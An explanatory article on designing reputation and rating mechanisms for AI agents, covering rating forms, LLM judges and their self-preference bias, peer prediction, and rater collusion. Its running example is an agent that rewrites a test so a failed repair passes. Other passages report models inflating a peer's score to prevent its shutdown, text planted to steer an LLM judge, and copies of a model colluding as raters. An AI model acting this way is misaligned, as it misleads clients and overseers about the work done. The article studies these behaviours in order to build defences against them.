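# Reputation mechanisms for AI agents: how ratings are given, combined, shown, timed, aged and attributed

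## What a reputation mechanism does and why AI agents change the problem

A reputation mechanism collects reports on how agents behaved in past dealings and shows the result to those who may deal with them next. Seller feedback on the auction site eBay is the best-known example. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a user or an organisation. People and other programs now hire such agents to repair code, fetch data or buy services, often with no way to check the work beforehand. Several groups have begun to build reputation mechanisms for these agents. Most of the theory and nearly all of the field evidence come from markets of people, and some of it probably does not carry over to AI agents.

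### One rating, from the job to the next client

Suppose a client hires an agent to repair a fault in a program. Instead of looking for the fault, the agent rewrites the test so that the program seems to pass. The client, an outside reviewer or an automatic check then has to notice this and file a rating, which is a report about one interaction. The mechanism adds the bad rating to the agent's record, which is everything it stores about the agent, and recomputes the score, the number or label that stands for many ratings. If 49 of the agent's 50 earlier ratings were good, its share of good ratings falls from 98 to 96 per cent. The next client looks at that figure, perhaps next to a rival's, and decides whom to hire. An agent that expects clients to use its score this way has a reason to do the repair properly.

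AI agents can already use a reputation mechanism. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that an agent can query before it uses a tool, a data source or another agent. The agent can then send Cairn a rating afterwards.

Any of these steps can fail. The client may never look at the test, or may look but not bother to report. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), a survey of online feedback, cites eBay data in which buyers rated the seller after only 52.1 per cent of transactions. Even when clients do report, a drop in the rating from 98 to 96 per cent may not change anyone's decision.

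### Deterring bad work and finding good agents

The agent in the example could have done the repair but chose not to. Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to do worse work when the other side cannot check it beforehand. A reputation helps here because bad work now can lose the agent work later. Adverse selection is a different problem, the difficulty of telling good agents from bad ones before dealing with them. An agent whose model cannot follow the program's logic will fail however much it stands to lose, so a record can only help clients avoid it.

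A change at eBay made it possible to measure the two effects separately. In May 2008 the site stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, so buyers no longer had to fear revenge for a complaint. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users between July 2006 and July 2009. They measured seller behaviour with a separate set of star ratings, which eBay published only as averages and did not change. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave the market any faster. It seems that the bad sellers stayed and behaved better, which means the change reduced moral hazard but not adverse selection. Klein and colleagues reason that these sellers could easily behave better. An AI agent that lacks the skill for a job cannot improve so easily, at least until its owner changes the model,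 so the balance between the two effects may well be different for agents.

Choosing agents and skills carefully is important in agent markets. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, cites findings that 12 to 20 per cent of the add-on skills in some agent repositories were intentionally harmful. Choosing well is also hard. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, point out that competence in one kind of task does not reliably transfer to another, so a good record in debugging is weak evidence about security audits. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation scheme for language models that debate a question together, starts from the same observation. An agent's score may also fail to reflect its quality. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and the judged quality had almost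 no correlation with the platform's karma points (r = 0.02). The model's judgments can be wrong too, but a client who used karma to choose an agent would mostly have been selecting for popularity.

The two aims also conflict. A long record makes it easier to find the better agent, but it reduces the effect of each new rating. One bad rating takes an agent with five good ratings from 100 to 83 per cent, while the agent with fifty ratings above lost two points. Dellarocas describes Holmström's model of careers, in which employees work hardest at the start for this reason.

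### Indirect reciprocity

A client who hires the same agent every week hardly needs a reputation mechanism, since it can stop hiring that agent, which is a form of direct reciprocity. Direct reciprocity cannot do much in a market of strangers. In the eBay data that Dellarocas cites, 89 per cent of buyer and seller pairs traded just once in five months. Such a market has to rely on indirect reciprocity, which means treating an agent according to how it treated others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed in an evolutionary model that selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. Economists had the idea earlier, and *Stern-Judging* credits Sugden and Kandori.

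*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* contrasts the individual memory behind direct reciprocity with the collective memory of a group. A reputation mechanism is a designed collective memory, and it needs a norm to go with it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* splits such a norm into an assessment rule, which fixes how an action changes a reputation, and an action rule, which fixes how to treat somebody with that reputation. For example, "Rewriting the test earns a bad rating" is an assessment rule, and "Hire nobody below 95 per cent" is an action rule. The designer can usually only suggest action rules, because clients decide whom to hire.

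Reputation mechanisms work among people, though less well than lasting relationships. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) compared laboratory markets with feedback, without feedback, and with the same partners meeting repeatedly. According to Dellarocas, feedback substantially improved trading efficiency, but not to the level of the partners' market. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports that recent language models tested on CoopEval, a benchmark of cooperation mechanisms, consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas when no mechanism is in place.

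### When honesty pays

Take an agent that earns 3 on every honest job and 5 if it cheats, and let one bad rating end its career: no client hires it again. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of profit from the next job, between 0 and 1. It is low if the agent's owner is impatient, and also if there may well be no next job. Cheating brings 2 extra now. It costs 3 on the next job, worth 3d today, then 3 on the job after that, worth 3d², and so on, which adds up to 3d/(1 − d). Honesty pays if

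$$2 \le \frac{3d}{1-d}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d \ge 0.4.$$

At d = 0.3, the future payoff the agent would lose by cheating is worth about 1.3, so it cheats. At d = 0.5, that payoff is worth 3, and the agent stays honest.

If clients report only half of all cheating, an agent that cheats loses its future with probability one half. The right-hand side shrinks by half, and the threshold rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. If clients report a share p of cheating, d must be at least 2/(2 + 3p), which is about 0.87 when they report one cheat in ten. Unfair bad ratings also raise the threshold. If clients report every cheat but also give one honest job in ten a bad rating, the honest agent's future is shorter and worth less, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.44.

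Reputation therefore has no effect until patience reaches some minimum, and then it has a large one. Dellarocas reports the same jump from work with Bakos on much more general markets. They also found that linking separate markets has the same effect as raising the discount factor. For example, an agent might do one job a month in each of ten marketplaces, for an owner who values next month's profit at 0.35 times this month's. The agent cheats in all ten if each marketplace keeps its own records. Pooling the records means the next job at risk is only three days away, which raises d to about 0.90 and makes honesty clearly more profitable.

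The example optimistically holds the temptation fixed at 2. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business and whose potential gain from cheating grows with that business, so a good reputation becomes both more valuable to keep and more tempting to exploit. If a single job is ten times the usual size, cheating on it brings 20 extra while future jobs remain the usual size, and the threshold rises to 0.87. Earning a good score and then cheating while it still attracts work is called reputation milking.

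### From auction sites to agent registries

eBay introduced its feedback system in February 1996, a few months after its first auction. As Klein and colleagues recount, any user could at first rate any other, and only from February 2000 did every new rating have to concern a particular transaction. By the early 2000s computer scientists were proposing reputation schemes for peer-to-peer networks and for societies of software agents, though Dellarocas objected that none of the decentralised proposals came with a rigorous analysis of the behaviour it would induce. Comparable systems for web services stayed prototypes, according to Chard and colleagues, because they lacked raters. Agent registries are much newer, and payment came before reputation. Gatta and colleagues date x402, a protocol through which programs pay for online services, to May 2025. The proposal for ERC-8004, a public registry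 of agents and their ratings on the Ethereum blockchain, followed in August 2025, and in February 2026 came ERC-8183, under which a client's payment stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work.

### What is different about AI agents

Riley warns against treating everything about agents as new, because although development and adoption have become faster and easier, somebody still ships the software and somebody still authorises it. That seems right, but the added speed and ease are enough to change most of the numbers in the example.

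Losing future work punishes an agent only if it cannot come back under another name. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. It was already easy for people on auction sites, and Gatta and colleagues argue that it matters more when software can create and run identities automatically. If a new identity is free and clients hire newcomers as readily as anyone else, an agent loses no future work by cheating, and no value of d makes honesty more profitable. When agents are easy to copy, one party can also run many identities that pose as independent, known as Sybil identities, and use them to praise one another.

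An agent can also keep its name while the model behind it changes. An owner can replace an expensive model with a cheap one overnight and keep the score, though the old ratings then describe a model the agent no longer uses. Dellarocas mentions a similar case, an economic model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm's type may change at random in every period. The uncertainty helps there because clients can never be sure of a firm, so its latest results keep mattering. An owner who chooses when to swap models is a harder case, because the best time to swap is when the score is high. Even without a swap, an agent's behaviour may drift, which is why *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) gives recent ratings more weight.

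The speed at which AI agents work can favour either honesty or cheating. An agent with hundreds of jobs a day has its next job minutes away, which puts d very close to 1 and favours honesty. But it may also finish many jobs before its first bad rating appears. If it can finish ten, an agent that cheats at all will cheat on all ten, and the threshold in the example becomes the tenth root of 0.4, about 0.91. An agent with d = 0.99 would still be honest. If it can finish a hundred, the threshold is just above 0.99, and the same agent would cheat.

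Language models can also be the raters. In Cairn, a small model judges a coding agent's tool calls as they happen, and Chard and colleagues estimate that the added cost is negligible compared with that of the call itself. Model raters could report a far larger share of cheating than volunteers do. But the rated agent may have written some of the text the judge reads, and short phrases planted in that text can steer the judge. Cairn's rules therefore require the judge to give the lowest possible score to content that tries to issue instructions.

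Agents with different names and owners may also run on the same model. Their mistakes would then tend to coincide, so a bad rating for one should count somewhat against the others, and a rater built on that model might miss an error it should report. There is little direct evidence on this. In the closest experiments, Tewolde and co-workers gave language-model agents a score for their similarity to the other player. Cooperation generally rose with the reported score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison of the two models or from an arbitrary random control, so the agents seem to have responded to the score more than to any real similarity.

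The threat of losing future work may not deter a language model, because the model may not weigh profits at all. Telling it to be honest is not a safe substitute. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of language-model merchants, finds that alignment through prompting does not guarantee honesty and that its effect varies with the model and the wording. The owner, who picks the model and decides when to abandon a name, does care about profit. Deterrence requires only that whoever makes the choice also bears the loss, and for AI agents that will often be the owner.

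### The choices a designer makes

The operator of an online mechanism decides who may take part, what to ask them, how to combine the answers and what to publish. Dellarocas listed this control, along with scale and the new difficulties of dealing online, as a difference between such mechanisms and traditional word of mouth. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, a later analysis, adds two decisions, how to treat missing feedback and what rules to set for admitting newcomers. The table lists the main choices for AI agents and the part of the worked example that each one changes. Shrinkage, in the third row, means pulling a score towards a neutral value when it is based on few ratings. A half-life is the time it takes a rating to lose half its original weight.

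| Choice | Options | What it alters in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What a rating covers | The outcome; the method; several qualities separately; each type of task separately | How much cheating a rater can detect |
| Who rates | The client; an expert reviewer; an automatic check; a language model | The share of cheating reported, and of honest work marked down by mistake |
| How ratings become a score | Sum; average; average with shrinkage; weights for each rater | How far one bad rating lowers the score |
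| What clients see | The full record; a score; a badge or pass mark | How much work a lower score costs |
| When a rating appears | At once; in batches; only after both sides have rated or a deadline has passed | How many jobs the agent can cheat on first |
| How ratings age | Not at all; only the latest ones count; a half-life | How long the punishment lasts |
| Whether raters give their names | Real name; lasting pseudonym; no name, with only totals public | Whether raters dare to report cheating |
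| What the record belongs to | An account; a model version; the owner | Whether the agent can escape the punishment |

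## What is rated, who rates it, and how honest ratings are encouraged

A rating has to summarize a whole job in the form the mechanism accepts. Suppose again that an agent rewrites a test instead of repairing the program. A client who can only choose between "success" and "failure" may well choose "success", because the test now passes, but might notice the trick if also required to answer a question about the agent's method. The form of the rating therefore affects the share of cheating that clients report, which was p in the calculation of when honesty benefits the agent. The choice of rater and the rater's reason to be honest also affect this share.

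### Forms of rating

| Form | What it reveals | How agents or raters can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Whether the work cleared one bar | The agent does just enough to clear the bar |
| Numerical scale | How good the work was, if raters use the scale alike | A rater exaggerates to move the average |
| Several dimensions | Where the agent is strong and where it is weak | The agent neglects a dimension that adds little to the total |
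| Written reasons | What happened, in enough detail for others to check | A rater invents a plausible story, or the agent plants text that steers a model reading its work |
| Verified outcome | Whether the result passed a check that others can repeat | The agent works to the check, or tampers with it |

A success-or-failure rating loses the most detail, but it leaves little room for exaggeration. On a ten-point scale, by contrast, a competitor who thinks a job deserves a 6 can give it a 1. If the agent's other nine ratings are all 8, its average becomes 7.3 instead of 7.8.

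Rating each quality separately shows differences that a single score hides, but adding the ratings together hides them again. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), raters marked feedback to programming students on five criteria, each from 0 to 2. Feedback with a total of 8 or more was generally acceptable, but a 0 on any criterion made it unacceptable. These two findings can conflict, since four 2s and a 0 also total 8. A repair agent could likewise get full marks for speed, price, clarity and a passing test, but a 0 for honesty. Requiring a minimum mark on each dimension would catch this.

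Written reasons take the rater longer and may reveal things about the client's business. They are most useful when a rating looks wrong, because a reviewer can check a reason such as "the agent edited the test file" against the file itself. A verified outcome doesn't require trusting the rater, but the agent can change the check meant to catch its faults, as it did in the example. A designer can keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, but faults that no test covers will still get through.

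### Rubrics and drifting scales

Two clients can agree completely about a repair and still rate it differently, because one gives 8 to anything that works and saves 9 and 10 for exceptional jobs, while the other starts at 5 and adds points for things she likes. An agent that works mostly for clients like the first will outrank an equally good agent that works mostly for clients like the second. The problem gets worse when a registry collects ratings from many services, as ERC-8004 does, because the ratings may not be on the same scale.

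A written rubric, which describes the work that deserves each mark, reduces these differences. Chen and colleagues first tried a rubric with four levels per criterion, found that raters could not reliably tell them apart, and settled on three. Their three human raters then went through three rounds of calibration, each time scoring 20 pieces of feedback separately, discussing their disagreements and refining the wording. Over all 360 pieces, any two of them gave the same mark about 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI's model o1, which had the finished rubric but no calibration, matched a given human about 69 per cent of the time. The gap may partly reflect a difference between people and models, but it suggests that raters need worked examples as well as definitions.

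Agreement between raters does not by itself show that a rubric is useful. The raters agreed most often on whether the feedback sounded conversational, giving identical marks in over 90 per cent of cases, because almost all of it got a 2. That criterion was therefore little help in choosing between options.

Ratings on human platforms tend to rise until most of them are top marks. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market and found that ratings became less informative as they rose. They attribute the rise to raters rounding up because they do not want to harm the worker. Once most workers have top marks, an honest middling mark does more damage, so the next rater feels more pressure to round up. A rubric should slow the rise, since a rater who rounds up has to claim that the work met a description it did not meet.

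Clients may feel less sympathy for a program than for a freelancer, but raters that are themselves models may still be lenient. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found language models inflating another model's evaluation score, without being told to protect it, when a low score would have led to its shutdown. It is unclear whether models would do the same when a low score would only mean less work for the other agent.

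### Who files the rating

The client knows what it asked for and sees how the result holds up in use. It also has its own interests, especially if it competes with the agent it rates. Jurca and Faltings (2003), in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, list three reasons such a client might not report honestly. Any honest report helps competitors, who get the information for free. Praise lowers the client's own standing relative to the agent it praises, and may increase demand for a supplier whose time is scarce. A false complaint has the opposite effects, which makes it attractive. Fear of retaliation can also stop a client from submitting a rating, depending on when the ratings appear.

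A third party, such as a specialist reviewer, usually has no stake in the job. But somebody has to pay the reviewer, and if the rated agents do, the reviewer has a reason to rate them generously. Expert time is also too expensive for most small jobs, so reviewers would probably rate only a sample of jobs.

An automatic check costs very little, and no agent can bribe it. For a code repair, it could run hidden tests, confirm that the agent did not change the existing tests, and record the delivery time. But it cannot assess anything its designer did not think of.

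A language-model judge can read the full log of a job and apply a rubric to it, which covers much of what a fixed check misses. It also makes mistakes that a fixed check would not, so there is little reason to use one when a program can settle the question. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. The criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where they are unit tests for code. The models correctly judged whether an answer met a criterion in 81 to 91 per cent of cases on IFEval and 46 to 97 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

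A designer can divide the rating among several raters. Hidden tests can check whether the fault is gone, a model can read the changes for signs of cheating, and the client can report whether the repair solved its actual problem.

### Language models rating one another

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete experiment so far in which agents rate each other. In January 2026, twelve language models from several companies each wrote 35 questions, for a total of 420. Every model answered all the questions and then scored every answer from 1 to 10, giving a reason of 8 to 20 words for each score. The scoring rubric put correctness first and included an instruction to use the full range. The ranking excluded the scores that models gave themselves, leaving 55,440 scores from other models.

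The models judged everything three times. In the main condition, they saw the answers in random order without names. In the second, they also saw which model had written each answer. In the third, they saw the answers without names in a fixed order. Comparing the conditions shows how names and order affect the scores.

Peer scores were fairly good. A model's average peer score had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test with known answers about common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Self-scores did much worse, with a correlation of 0.54 on TruthfulQA. These figures compare whole models, but a rating concerns a single job. When a human scored 540 individual answers to the models' own questions, the correlation with peer scores was only 0.52. The judges also had no web access, so they could not check the facts in answers about current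 events. In the human audit, 34 of the 57 answers marked below 7 contained wrong or incomplete information of this kind.

The ratings also showed several biases. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, although a few scored them lower. Showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. When the order was fixed, the same model always came first. It scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order, but another model might have gained less from that position. Models that did well as respondents tended to be harsher judges, with a correlation of -0.69, though twelve models are too few to generalise from.

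Margalit and colleagues adjusted for judges' severity in two ways, and the ranking hardly changed, with no model moving more than two places. But every judge had scored every model, so a harsh judge lowered all the models' scores alike. In a market, each agent is rated only by its own clients, and a run of harsh ones would lower only that agent's rating. A reputation mechanism therefore needs the correction more than the experiment did, but has less overlap between raters from which to estimate it.

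No model in the experiment stood to gain from the ratings it gave. Margalit and colleagues point out that if one did, excluding self-ratings would not stop it from manipulating the ranking, because it could still improve its own rank by rating its competitors lower.

### Models that favour themselves or their relatives

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compare different judges on the same answers. They took four families of freely downloadable models, had a large model from each family compare answers written by smaller models, and collected 9,312 verdicts. Results for two of the families show why comparing judges matters. The figures are the average share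 of the verdict that a family's answers received, with ties split evenly.

| | Qwen answers | Yi answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the judge of the same family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average share that this judge gave the other three families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Average share that the other three judges gave these same answers | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The first and third rows hold the answers fixed, and comparing them gives a lift of 7.6 points for both the Qwen and Yi judges. Comparing the first two rows instead gives a gap of 16 points for the Qwen judge and makes the Yi judge look fair, because the other judges also liked the Qwen answers and disliked the Yi answers. Across all four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the verdicts of human annotators who did not know which model had written each answer.

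The judges never saw any names, so hiding names does not remove this bias. One possible cause is familiarity. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, per word fragment, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

Other studies disagree about which models have the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma and a Llama judge favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *UDA* (2025) found that gaps between self-ratings and other judges' ratings ranged from -38 to +90 per cent on a single benchmark.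 It also cites earlier work in which visible names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones. A designer therefore cannot safely apply the same correction to every judge. Most of the models in these studies now have successors, so the bias would need to be measured again.

AI judges can favour their own work even when the criteria are precise. Pombal and colleagues measured how often judges passed work that objectively failed a criterion. Some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to do so when the work was their own. On LiveCodeBench most judges showed the bias, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, even though 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. On IFEval the effect was mostly small, and statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. I think the LiveCodeBench result need not involve any preference,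 because a model that misunderstood a task when it wrote the code will probably misunderstand it again when it checks the code.

A judge's mild bias towards agents related to it barely weakens deterrence. In the example where honesty is the better strategy from a discount factor of 0.4, if the judge overlooks 10 per cent of cheating by unrelated agents and 15 per cent by related ones, the thresholds become 0.43 and 0.44. If it overlooked 2 per cent and 40 per cent instead, they would be 0.40 and 0.53, a large enough difference to make some related agents cheat. Rankings are more sensitive to bias. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points, and a few points can decide which of two similar agents gets the job.

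When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Awuni and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, and in 55.4 per cent of cases the judge picked a different winner the second time. A judge that chose at random would do so half the time, so random error cannot explain the result. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which here would discard more than half of the verdicts. Scoring each job separately avoids the problem. Pombal and colleagues also found much less self-preference with separate verdicts than with direct comparisons.

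A panel of different models also helps, though the results depend on which models are in it. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges, each from a different model family, reduced self-preference without removing it and was at least as accurate as its members. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. The simplest precaution is to stop judges from rating agents that run on their own model family, but this requires knowing which model each agent runs on.

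### Peer prediction

Even an unbiased rater needs a reason to look closely and report what it saw. Paying only for correct ratings is usually impossible because there is no way to check which ratings are correct. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) instead proposes paying a rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report about the same agent, a method now known as peer prediction.

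Suppose a good agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and that everyone considers the two types equally likely. A rater hires the agent and sees a failure. Good agents fail one time in ten and bad agents seven times in ten, so the probability that this agent is good falls from 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. The probability that the next rater sees a success is then

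$$0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.875 \times 0.3 = 0.375.$$

After a success, the same calculation gives 0.75.

The rater reports only "success" or "failure". From this report, the mechanism forecasts the chance that the next rater will report success, which is 0.75 after a "success" and 0.375 after a "failure". When the next report arrives, the mechanism pays the first rater the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report.

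| | Next rater reports success | Next rater reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| This rater reported success | ln 0.75 = -0.29 | ln 0.25 = -1.39 |
| This rater reported failure | ln 0.375 = -0.98 | ln 0.625 = -0.47 |

Now take the rater who saw a failure, and assume that the next rater will be honest. The expected payments are

$$\text{honest: } 0.375 \times (-0.98) + 0.625 \times (-0.47) = -0.66$$

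$$\text{lying: } 0.375 \times (-0.29) + 0.625 \times (-1.39) = -0.97.$$

A rater who saw a success expects a payment of -0.56 for reporting honestly and -0.85 for lying. Honesty has the higher expected payment in both cases because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest on average when the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means that no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. The payments need not be negative, because adding 1.39 to each one raises the lowest to zero and leaves the comparisons unchanged.

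Miller and colleagues note that a mechanism can scale up the payments until effort is worthwhile for raters. In the example, a rater who reports success without looking receives -0.73 on average, while one who looks and reports honestly receives -0.60. The difference is 0.125 before rounding, so if a proper look takes effort worth 1 to the rater, the mechanism has to multiply all payments by eight. If it also raises them so that the lowest is zero, an honest rater receives about 6.3 per rating, roughly twice the profit of 3 that an agent made on an honest job in the earlier example. To fund the payments without running a deficit, an earlier paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) charges each one to a participant other than the one whose report the rater has to predict.

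In 2003, Jurca and Faltings proposed a mechanism that skips the forecasts, because these require accurate probabilities that a new market does not have. Broker agents sell reputation information and buy reports, paying a fixed amount for a report only if the next report about the same agent agrees with it. In a simulation of 5,000 simple agents that played about a thousand games each, raters that lied always or half the time ran out of the scheme's special currency and lost access to the service. The mechanism prevented about 40 per cent of the interactions in which somebody cheated. In theory, it works as long as fewer than half of all reports are false.

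Fixed payments for agreement also reward honesty only if an agent's next result is likely to match its last, and this fails for agents with the best reputations. If everyone is 90 per cent sure that an agent is good, the next rater still has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a success after a failure. A rater who saw the failure can therefore expect to earn more by reporting a success. This discourages the first complaint about a trusted agent, which is the one a client most needs to see.

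The forecasts partly correct for this. Once everybody knows exactly how good an agent is, one more report doesn't help predict the next one, so the forecast and the payment are the same whichever report a rater gives. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment of this kind can then reward honesty. Peer prediction works best for new agents and for agents whose quality may have changed.

### When raters coordinate

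Peer prediction can reward raters more for all giving the same report than for being honest, which is a more serious problem than its cost. Suppose all raters report success, whatever they saw. Each report then predicts the next one well and scores ln 0.75 = -0.29, compared with an average of -0.60 if everyone is honest. No rater gains by deviating, since a lone report of failure would score -0.98. Even if all raters always report failure, each scores -0.47, which is better than the honest average.

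*Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives an example in which clients are paid for rating a plumber. A client is paid only if another client's report agrees, and receives $1.54 for praise or $2.62 for a complaint. Honest clients average about $1.40, so they would all earn more if every client always complained. Any scheme that compares a yes-or-no report with just one other report has this flaw, so the paper proposes comparing it with several.

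With four clients, the mechanism can pay 12.37 for a complaint if exactly one of the other three clients reported being satisfied, and 6.29 for praise if exactly two did. It pays almost nothing otherwise. If all four give praise, they earn zero, whereas a client who is the only one to complain gets a token sum. Honesty becomes the only stable rule all four can share, provided they agree on one fixed rule in advance and cannot pay each other.

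Stronger forms of collusion are harder to stop. If all raters can talk after they have seen the results, no payment gives each of them a strict reason to be honest. If they can only talk beforehand, some dishonest arrangement always remains stable, though the mechanism can make it unprofitable. The mechanism can do better if some raters are always honest. Jurca and Faltings then look for payments that make honesty best for each colluder, whatever the other colluders report. No such payments exist when more than half of the raters collude. In 5,000 randomly generated cases, the cost of these payments began to rise exponentially when colluders exceeded about a third of the raters.

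They also consider one party that runs many identities and pools the income. They require only that the group's reports be accurate in total, and one honest rater outside the group was usually enough to make this possible. The cost was higher than for separate colluders, and it rose steeply once the group made up more than half of the raters.

### Raters that are copies of one model

Copies of a model with the same instructions will tend to follow the same rule, even without a secret agreement. The four-client payments were meant to solve a similar case, but they work by giving a single rater a reason to depart from the shared rule, and copies may well all change their behaviour together. The payments therefore need to be judged by what the whole group earns. Under the plumber payments, four copies that swapped every report, praising bad work and condemning good work, would average about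 2.55 each, while four honest copies would average 1.82. An owner who controlled all four could earn even more by having one copy praise the plumber and three complain, whatever happened. That would bring in 37.11 in total, compared with about 7.30 for honest reports.

Copies can also defeat the mechanism without lying. If two copies both overlook the rewritten test, both honestly report success, their reports agree, and peer prediction pays them well. The payment rewards whatever the raters have in common, which for copies includes the errors they both tend to miss. Higher payments would not help, because neither copy has detected its mistake.

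A cautious designer would therefore count all copies of a model as a single coalition. If 12 of 26 ratings come from one model, that share is below the theoretical limit of one half but well above the practical limit of one third. The designer can also compare each report only with reports from other model families, although different families make some of the same mistakes.

Honest outside reviewers offer more protection, but mixing a few of them in among the copies would not be enough. In the worked example, if every other model rater always reports success, a rater who saw a failure gains from honesty only when at least 69 per cent of the reports used for comparison come from honest reviewers. A cheaper mechanism has reviewers check one job in ten at random, pays a model rater only when its report can be compared with a reviewer's, and multiplies that payment by ten. The average payment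 to an honest rater stays the same, and the other copies no longer affect it. The reviewers must not run on the same model as the raters.

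## How ratings are combined into a score

A client choosing among forty agents will not read all their ratings, so a mechanism usually gives each agent a single score. The formula determines how much a bad job hurts the agent and how much damage a dishonest rater can do. A formula that reduces the effect of false complaints also reduces the effect of true ones.

### Sums and averages

The simplest score is a sum that adds one point for every good rating and subtracts one for every bad rating. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* reports that eBay used such a sum, covering the last six months of ratings. A sum favors agents with many ratings, so an agent with 100 good ratings and 40 bad ones scores 60 and outranks an agent with 50 good ratings and no bad ones.

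An average corrects this, but it ignores the number of ratings. An agent with one perfect rating has an average of 100 per cent and outranks an agent with 98 good ratings out of 100, although the client knows almost nothing about the first agent. An agent without ratings has no average, and if its first rating is a false complaint, it gets the lowest average possible.

### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat the score as an estimate of how likely the next job is to go well. Call this probability p, and suppose that before any ratings arrive, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. An agent with a given p collects a particular series of r good and s bad ratings with probability $p^r(1-p)^s$. Once the ratings are in, each value of p is plausible in proportion to this expression, and the result is the curve that statisticians call a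 Beta distribution. The score is its mean:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^r(1-p)^s\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^r(1-p)^s\,dp} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

One way to combine ratings is to add one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, then take the ordinary average. Seven good ratings and one bad one give 0.8, where the plain average gives 0.875. An agent without ratings scores 0.5. A newcomer with one perfect rating scores 0.67, below the 0.97 of an agent with 98 good ratings out of 100, whereas the plain average would rank the newcomer first.

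A rating can be partly good and partly bad. For example, a half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s. The mechanism combines ratings from several raters by adding their contributions, in any order. Jøsang and Ismail point out that this assumes the ratings are independent. Ratings from copies of one model don't meet that assumption.

### Shrinkage

Cairn, the reputation service that Chard and colleagues built for agents, starts from the Beta score and pulls it further towards 0.5. Each rating has a weight, for example 1 if the rater used the agent and 0.5 if it only inspected it. With n as the total weight of all ratings, so that n = r + s, Cairn calculates a confidence c and then the score:

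$$c = \frac{n}{n+3}, \qquad \text{score} = c \cdot \frac{r+1}{r+s+2} + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1}{2}.$$

Cairn's ratings also lose weight as they age, but the figures below don't include this effect. If a new agent receives the worst possible rating, its Beta score falls to 1/3 and its confidence is 1/4, so its final score is 1/12 + 3/8 = 0.458. An agent with 20 perfect ratings has a Beta score of 21/22 and a confidence of 20/23, which gives a final score of 0.895. If it then betrays a client and receives the worst possible rating, its Beta score falls to 21/23, its confidence rises to 21/24, and its final score is still 0.861.

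| Record before the bad rating | Plain average | Beta score | Cairn's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | none → 0 | 0.500 → 0.333 | 0.500 → 0.458 |
| 5 perfect ratings | 1.000 → 0.833 | 0.857 → 0.750 | 0.723 → 0.667 |
| 20 perfect ratings | 1.000 → 0.952 | 0.955 → 0.913 | 0.895 → 0.861 |
| 100 perfect ratings | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.990 → 0.981 | 0.976 → 0.967 |

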